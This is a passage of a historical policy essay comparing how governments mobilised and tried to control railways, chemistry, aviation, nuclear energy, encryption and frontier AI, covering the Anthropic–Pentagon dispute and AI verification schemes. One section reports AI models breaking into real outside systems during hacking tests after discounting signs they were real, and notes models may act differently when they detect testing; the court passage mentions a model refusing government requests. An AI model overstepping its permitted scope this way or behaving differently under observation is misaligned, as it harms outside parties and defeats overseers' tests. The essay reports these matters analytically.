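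Some later evidence favours the critics. In 2000 the police reported encountering encryption in 22 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the plain text. Few telephones encrypted calls then, so the figure is weak evidence about today's phones. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure how much intelligence they lost abroad. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

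### Why the controls gave way

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That November, President Clinton moved most encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. He dropped that condition in 1998. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review.

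Foreign competition was probably the most important reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Online shopping had also given millions of voters a reason to want encryption. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

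The NSA looked for other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents that Snowden leaked described a programme to influence commercial products and standards. Cryptographers already suspected that the NSA had put a back door in one standard, a method for generating random numbers that NIST had approved in 2006. NIST withdrew it in 2014. The next year the equipment maker Juniper found that someone had altered its version of the method, and that the change could have let the intruder read its customers' traffic.

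### The cost of export-grade encryption

Many programs went on supporting the weak export ciphers after the law no longer required them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a cipher. An attacker between them could alter the browser's request so that the website sent an old 512-bit RSA key, and many browsers accepted it although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key in about seven hours, for roughly $100 of rented computing. Because many websites used the same temporary key for days, factoring one key could be enough to read and alter many connections. At first, more than a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable.

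Researchers found a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method two months later. In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used another old protocol with 40-bit export ciphers and threatened about a third of encrypted websites. Companies fixed their software quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals used these attacks widely. But the weak ciphers had left users, including Americans, exposed for years after the policy that produced them ended.

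### The disclosures of December 2026

By 2026 the NSA was urging organisations to use stronger encryption. RSA and related methods were already due for replacement, because a large enough quantum computer could find p and q quickly, and NIST had published the first "post-quantum" substitutes in 2024. Then researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, while testing unreleased AI models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, consulted it about what to disclose and withheld their methods. In a joint statement in December, they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They also brought forward plans to replace their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

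On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" and told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. The same day, in a joint notice, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *‘Do not ignore this’*, published by Hindustan Times, Reuters reporters could not reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the main danger is some years away, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later, and some equipment is very hard to update.

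NIST (2026) also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and promised to retire older standards sooner, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that a US federal memo in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Britain has similar targets of 2031 and 2035, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

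IBM had kept a comparable secret half a century earlier. While designing DES in 1974, its researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, did not publish the method. The Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently expect to have much less time before others catch up, since they cited other countries' AI laboratories as a reason to hurry.

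## Frontier AI as a case of mobilisation, 2022–2026

The American government paid for much of early computing, but private companies built the leading AI systems mainly with their own money and their investors'. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 2026 a few technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and soldiers were using many of the same models as office workers. The Pentagon was also in court with one of its suppliers over who decides how the military may use a model.

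### Money, chips and electricity

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together spent $31 billion on buildings and equipment in the mid-2010s and $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) by the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald. That equals about a sixth of American businesses' annual investment, although some of the money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI.

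PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that the five spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A mobilisation that depends on investors can stop when they lose confidence, even if governments want it to continue.

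Private owners also control the leading models. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and on 19 November 2026 it became the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public. It raised a record $81 billion and was worth about $1.75 trillion when trading closed, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, which has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and others. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 27 years of revenue, though revenue was growing very fast. Google sells computing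 to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it.

The American government influences who can build frontier AI most strongly through chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the United States banned sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Donald Trump relaxed them, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds.

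Data centres also need a great deal of power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their use could more than double by 2030. Some technology companies have turned to nuclear energy. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. The closed reactor's owner plans to restart it.

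### State programmes in the United States and China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. It did not ask the government to own the laboratories.

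A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He ordered the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, and to build AI systems that could speed up research. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. An executive order cannot provide new money, so the programme depends on funding from Congress and on technology that the companies have already developed.

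The Pentagon also chose to buy from private suppliers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website where about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could use commercial models. In a January 2026 strategy, it said the armed forces should have the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

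These are small sums for the companies. The Pentagon agreement could have brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year for two years, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. As a customer, the US government therefore has much less influence over AI developers than it had over computer makers in the 1950s.

China has put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 instructed officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It set targets for more than 70 per cent of these areas to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It does not define such use precisely, so officials may be able to report success without much real change.

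The Chinese government also encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces, under a policy called military-civil fusion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes won the most work, but most of the suppliers with more than one contract were newer firms with no declared state ownership. The contracts suggest that military-civil fusion is closer to ordinary procurement than to the system American officials often describe, in which the military gets whatever a Chinese company invents. However, public notices leave out the most secret projects.

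### Soldiers, executives and data centres

Many AI companies once avoided military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024. A year later, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons.

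The American company Palantir now sells software that grew out of Project Maven. It combines battlefield information and helps officers identify targets, and both the American military and NATO use it. Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million to use it for five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The Polish defence minister said that his forces would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". *This Week in Palantalk* argues that Poland will still depend on a foreign company, because Palantir will write and update the software.

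In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four current and former technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer and a former head of research at OpenAI. They advise the army on technology in a unit called Detachment 201. The army said they would stay out of decisions affecting their employers, but critics saw a conflict of interest because those companies sell or hope to sell to the Pentagon. Britain did something similar in 1865, when it gave volunteer commissions to railway managers and civil engineers so that they could plan the movement of troops.

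Civilian AI infrastructure has also come under attack. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Local banks and other customers lost service. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military. The centres provided general cloud computing, so Iran may not have been targeting AI in particular. But a company that serves both banks and armed forces from similar data centres gives an enemy a reason to treat all of them as targets.

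### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter the model or shut it down.

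In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal operations on its own, and that those who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans from their data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should have no veto. In January 2026 he ordered that all new Pentagon contracts for AI allow any lawful use.

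Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military business. He also said he might force the company to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to the armed forces and as essential to them.

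Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to switch. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive the label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little, but the company told the court that losing contractors as well could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

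The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, and the company need not have a bad motive |
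| Free speech claim | Accepted, because the government had punished criticism | Rejected |
| Effect | Overturns this label and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, and stops agencies enforcing Trump's order | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to agreement. In April, officials were also discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

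The appeals court majority in Washington said the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement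 of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon's concern was real, since an officer cannot plan around a tool that may refuse an order. But the same concern applies to every language model, because no buyer can fully check what a developer has trained into it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Unless the two companies' terms differ more than these descriptions suggest, the limits do not explain why the Pentagon punished only Anthropic.

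By early September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Contractors must certify that they do not use Claude in military work, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

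Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers would have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist a company for any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three similar rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

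The government has meanwhile used its supply chain powers for other purposes. In December 2026, Howard and Lerman's *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* described new federal restrictions on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as a sign that these powers were becoming more important.

### Public use and opposition

AI chatbots spread quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI of some kind. The Soviet air societies had needed a state campaign to recruit millions of members, but no government had to organise the uptake of ChatGPT, which was free and worked on phones and computers that people already owned.

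AI is heavily used but not popular. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans said the spread of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The most effective organised opposition has been local. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise have fought plans for data centres in many parts of the United States. Data Center Watch, a research project tracking these campaigns, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data-centre construction. The Korea Times suggests that AI helped Democrats sceptical of data centres to win the midterm elections of November 2026, though voters had many other reasons.

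Campaigns to slow the technology itself have achieved less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not stop. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and the public supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser.

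Anthropic chose to slow down slightly in November 2026. Amodei said the company would begin training its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters, says internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. He called the training delay a substantial concession because he thought the leading American companies were only a few months apart and usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. The six-week delay was short compared with the pause that campaigners had requested from the whole industry in 2023.

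A few people want the state to take over. In 2023 Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, argued in Politico that only nationalisation could control AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running its own project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Neither the Genesis Mission nor the Pentagon's contracts amount to a state takeover. Hegseth threatened to go further by invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have compelled Anthropic to provide a service but left the company in private hands.

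### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several companies lost control of their models' behaviour in tests meant to be harmless. Developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it practice targets on an isolated network. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

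Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September, concluded that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on with the task. It classed this behaviour as misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended. It found no attempt to hide what had happened in those four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that a Google model had entered the systems of three companies.

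Better isolation would have prevented these particular break-ins. The models' poor judgement came from training and is harder to correct. Developers can retrain and retest a model, but it may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

### Laws, evaluators and declarations

The American federal government has few binding rules for frontier AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training projects and the results of safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that set up voluntary testing by the National Security Agency. Members of Congress also lack information about what the companies know. MeriTalk reported that two members asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption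 on 30 November 2026, hours before Anthropic published new research on attacking encryption.

State governments have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any American state.

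These state laws mainly inform the public and regulators. They do not require developers to get permission before training a model, so they barely limit who can build frontier AI. They also may not last, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States can also use older laws, and in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

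The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act excludes military uses, much as the Chicago Convention excluded military aircraft.

Some companies have let outsiders watch their work more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot stop them publishing their findings, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators inside a company can see much more than a regulator who reads its reports. However, they are there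 by invitation, while chemical weapons inspectors have a treaty right to enter a factory.

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk.

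Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight for managing the risks of AI. He cannot compel any government to negotiate. The framework would cover most frontier developers only if both the United States and China accepted it.

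## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The table below answers the five questions for each technology.

| Technology | Who built it | How fast mobilisation came | Civil-military line | Control tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Mostly private companies, with a larger state role in Belgium and France | Decades of building, then 350,000 German troops moved in 11 days in 1870 | The same track carried freight and armies | Military commissions, state purchase, wartime seizure | Armies got their troop trains, but supply often broke down |
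| Electricity | Private companies in the United States | About 45 years from the first factory motor to four-fifths of driving capacity | The same generators and telephones served forts and homes | Wiring codes, price regulation, public supply | Safety rules and supply spread, with no limit on military use |
| Industrial chemistry | Private companies, with state subsidies in wartime | Months in 1914–15 | Dye and fertiliser works also made gas and explosives | Bans on use (1899, 1925), then a ban on possession with inspections (1997) | The 1899 ban failed in 1915; the largest declared stocks are gone, but some states have still used gas |
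| Aviation | Private inventors, then companies selling to armies and airlines | Eight years from first flight to first bombing; state campaigns between the wars | Blurred in the 1920s, clearer by the mid-1930s | German disarmament, plans for an international air force, common safety rules | Limits on bombers failed; safety rules lasted |
| Nuclear energy | Governments, through private contractors | Three years to build a bomb, decades to spread nuclear power | The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | International ownership, then safeguards | The ownership plan failed; nine countries have the bomb |
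| Computing and encryption | Companies and universities, at first with defence money | Military buyers came first; civilians bought most American chips from 1967 | Armies came to buy civilian parts, and shoppers came to need ciphers | Export limits, police access to keys | The United States dropped most limits by 2000, but weak ciphers lingered |
| Frontier AI | Private companies, with investors' money | About 100 million users within two months | Soldiers and office workers use many of the same models | Chip export controls, disclosure laws, contract terms, voluntary pledges | Unsettled; American developers must disclose more but need no permission to build |

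Governments did not keep a technology out of military hands in any of these cases once armed forces wanted it. Rules about how a technology behaves, such as wiring codes and airworthiness standards, lasted longest, because users everywhere wanted safe machines and no country gained much by ignoring the rules. Limits on military use, such as the 1899 gas rules, did worse. Rules about behaviour are difficult to apply to frontier AI, because its makers understand its behaviour less well than anything else about it.

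War explains much of the difference in speed between German chemistry and American electrification. Frontier AI reached ordinary users faster than any of the other six technologies, and without a war. It also reached the public before it reached most soldiers, the opposite order from nuclear energy and computing.

Ownership does not explain which controls worked. Private companies built the chemical industry and governments built the first nuclear plants, yet both industries now admit international inspectors. Private companies also built most aircraft and computers, but no international body searches the factories that make them for weapons.

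### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Vaynman and Volpe look for the explanation in the technology itself. In any arms control agreement, each side must be able to check whether the other is cheating. But an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help in a war, and governments often prefer an arms race to that risk. The severity of the problem depends on how easily military uses of the technology can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used within the military and the civilian economy (integration).

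States need more monitoring when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Spy satellites can count battleships, but inspectors have to enter a plant to find out whether a fermenter is producing vaccine or a biological weapon.

High integration makes it riskier to let an inspector in. Other weapons may use the same parts as the one being inspected, and a widely used weapon is usually kept near other equipment, so the inspector could learn about those too. In civilian factories, an inspector can learn how much the country could produce in wartime and which buildings an enemy should bomb. Inspectors can also learn trade secrets, although Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry more about military secrets.

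| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring, and it exposes little | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | "Dead zone": states need inspections that they cannot afford to accept |

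Vaynman and Volpe present this as one of several influences. Even a technology in the best position may remain uncontrolled if two governments do not want to agree.

### The evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. Five changed so much over time that they count twice, making 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration, then compared the ratings with treaties, failed talks and government records. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

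Rockets and spacecraft provide the most persuasive evidence, because the technology changed while the two main negotiators stayed the same. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By 1971 American intelligence could tell the two kinds of rocket apart from a distance, and the missile agreements of the 1970s included no inspections. Better satellites helped, but in their 1971 estimate American analysts stressed how different the rockets and their launch sites had become.

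Weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to restrict. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses both relied on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, around the time of the first round, so hostility between them cannot fully explain why the talks failed.

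Some of the other ratings are less convincing. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement exists, but they record no attempt to negotiate one. They also give chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identical scores, then put only the biological ones in the dead zone. The outcomes differ too, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) observes that talks on biological inspections failed partly because of ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. Finally, Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and rated the technologies, and they knew how each negotiation had ended.

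### How well the earlier cases fit

Nuclear energy fits well. Its civilian and military plants look alike, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no broader military concerns. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb. The Soviet refusal of 1946 fits less well, since the fear of exposing bombing targets suggests that a secretive state can worry that inspections of even an isolated technology will reveal too much.

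Vaynman and Volpe's ratings of chemical technology fit the form of the agreements. The Geneva Protocol covered only use in war, which is the easiest part to observe, and the later Convention combined intrusive inspections with protection for trade secrets. But the ratings stay the same from 1850 to 2020, so they cannot explain why governments accepted inspectors in the 1990s after doing without them in 1925.

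Aviation is the hardest case to place. Vaynman and Volpe rate aeroplanes as easy to distinguish and highly integrated from 1903 onwards, and they expect agreements with limited inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which restricted when and where inspectors could check numbers of combat aircraft, fits that expectation, but the failure of the Geneva conference does not. Holman's history of the "commercial bomber" suggests rating aircraft as hard to distinguish in the 1920s, which would put the Geneva failure in the dead zone, as the theory would predict. But there was still no agreement after airliners and bombers had diverged, because Germany was openly rearming.

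Railways and electricity barely test the theory. Vaynman and Volpe include railcars, which the victors of a war restricted for the losers. They don't include track or generators, which would probably fall in the dead zone. States have never agreed to limit electricity, but they had little to gain from doing so.

In computing, cyber weapons are in the dead zone, and governments have discussed limits on them without reaching an agreement. The theory does not cover the fight over encryption, because American export rules were one government's policy and needed no foreign inspectors.

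Military value explains some of what remains. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares how useful a weapon is with how horrible people consider it. It also considers whether an agreement is practical, which depends on a clear rule, the ability to obey it in battle, some means of checking compliance, and the number of countries that must join. These factors help explain why governments banned chemical weapons for everyone but let five countries keep nuclear ones, although Vaynman and Volpe put both technologies in the same category. They also help explain why states showed some restraint in bombing and submarine warfare early in a war, then found the limits impractical. The CNAS study is more useful for explaining whether states want an agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe better explain whether states can check compliance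 with it.

### Where frontier AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and those workings might reveal how a wide range of other weapons and products work. They suggest that governments try to regulate how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

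Military and civilian AI are easier to tell apart at some stages of development than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, rates this distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power and high for military hardware. The same chips can be used to model the climate or plan a war, and a developer can adapt a civilian model for military work with a little extra training. Hickey therefore thinks it more practical to limit particular weapons than the models inside them.

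This analysis is partly out of date. Hickey judged in 2024 that armed forces had made very little use of the most capable models, so civilian progress added little to military strength. Armed forces now use commercial models widely, which has increased integration and made it riskier to let foreign inspectors near the systems.

Most verification proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. A large data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but it may serve shoppers, intelligence agencies and weapons designers at the same time. Records of its activity could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, or how a company runs its most valuable experiments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance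 Initiative makes a similar point by contrasting road traffic statistics, which are easy to share, with state secrets and the formula for Coca-Cola.

Daley points out another difficulty, which earlier inspectors did not face. AI can help inspectors detect cheating but can also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking data, including data they stored years before. A government that fears this will hand over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

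His answer is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country could check exactly what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how such a system might work. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips did;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
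- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- each country's own intelligence services.

The idea is to compare this evidence with what a developer has declared, while keeping the model, data and code confidential. The rules would apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most of the economy would not be inspected. Baker and colleagues think that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat.

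Even successful verification would leave a gap between what inspectors can measure and the dangers that worry governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a substitute for a better rule, which would require developers to show that a model is safe. The substitute is needed because researchers do not yet know how to judge whether a developer has shown this. As training methods improve, a developer could also build a more dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

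AI need not stay in the dead zone. The superpowers made missiles easier to distinguish when they moved them into silos, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Governments could also lower AI's integration by keeping the largest training projects in data centres that do no military work, but the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial models suggests that integration is increasing.

### Vermeer's four models for governing AI

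Vermeer's 2024 study takes a more practical approach. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches each precedent to a kind of AI it might help govern.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
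| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lesson for AI | A model for dangerous AI that needs costly, traceable equipment | A model for low-risk AI | A warning against relying on control of software | A model for dangerous AI that is cheap to build |

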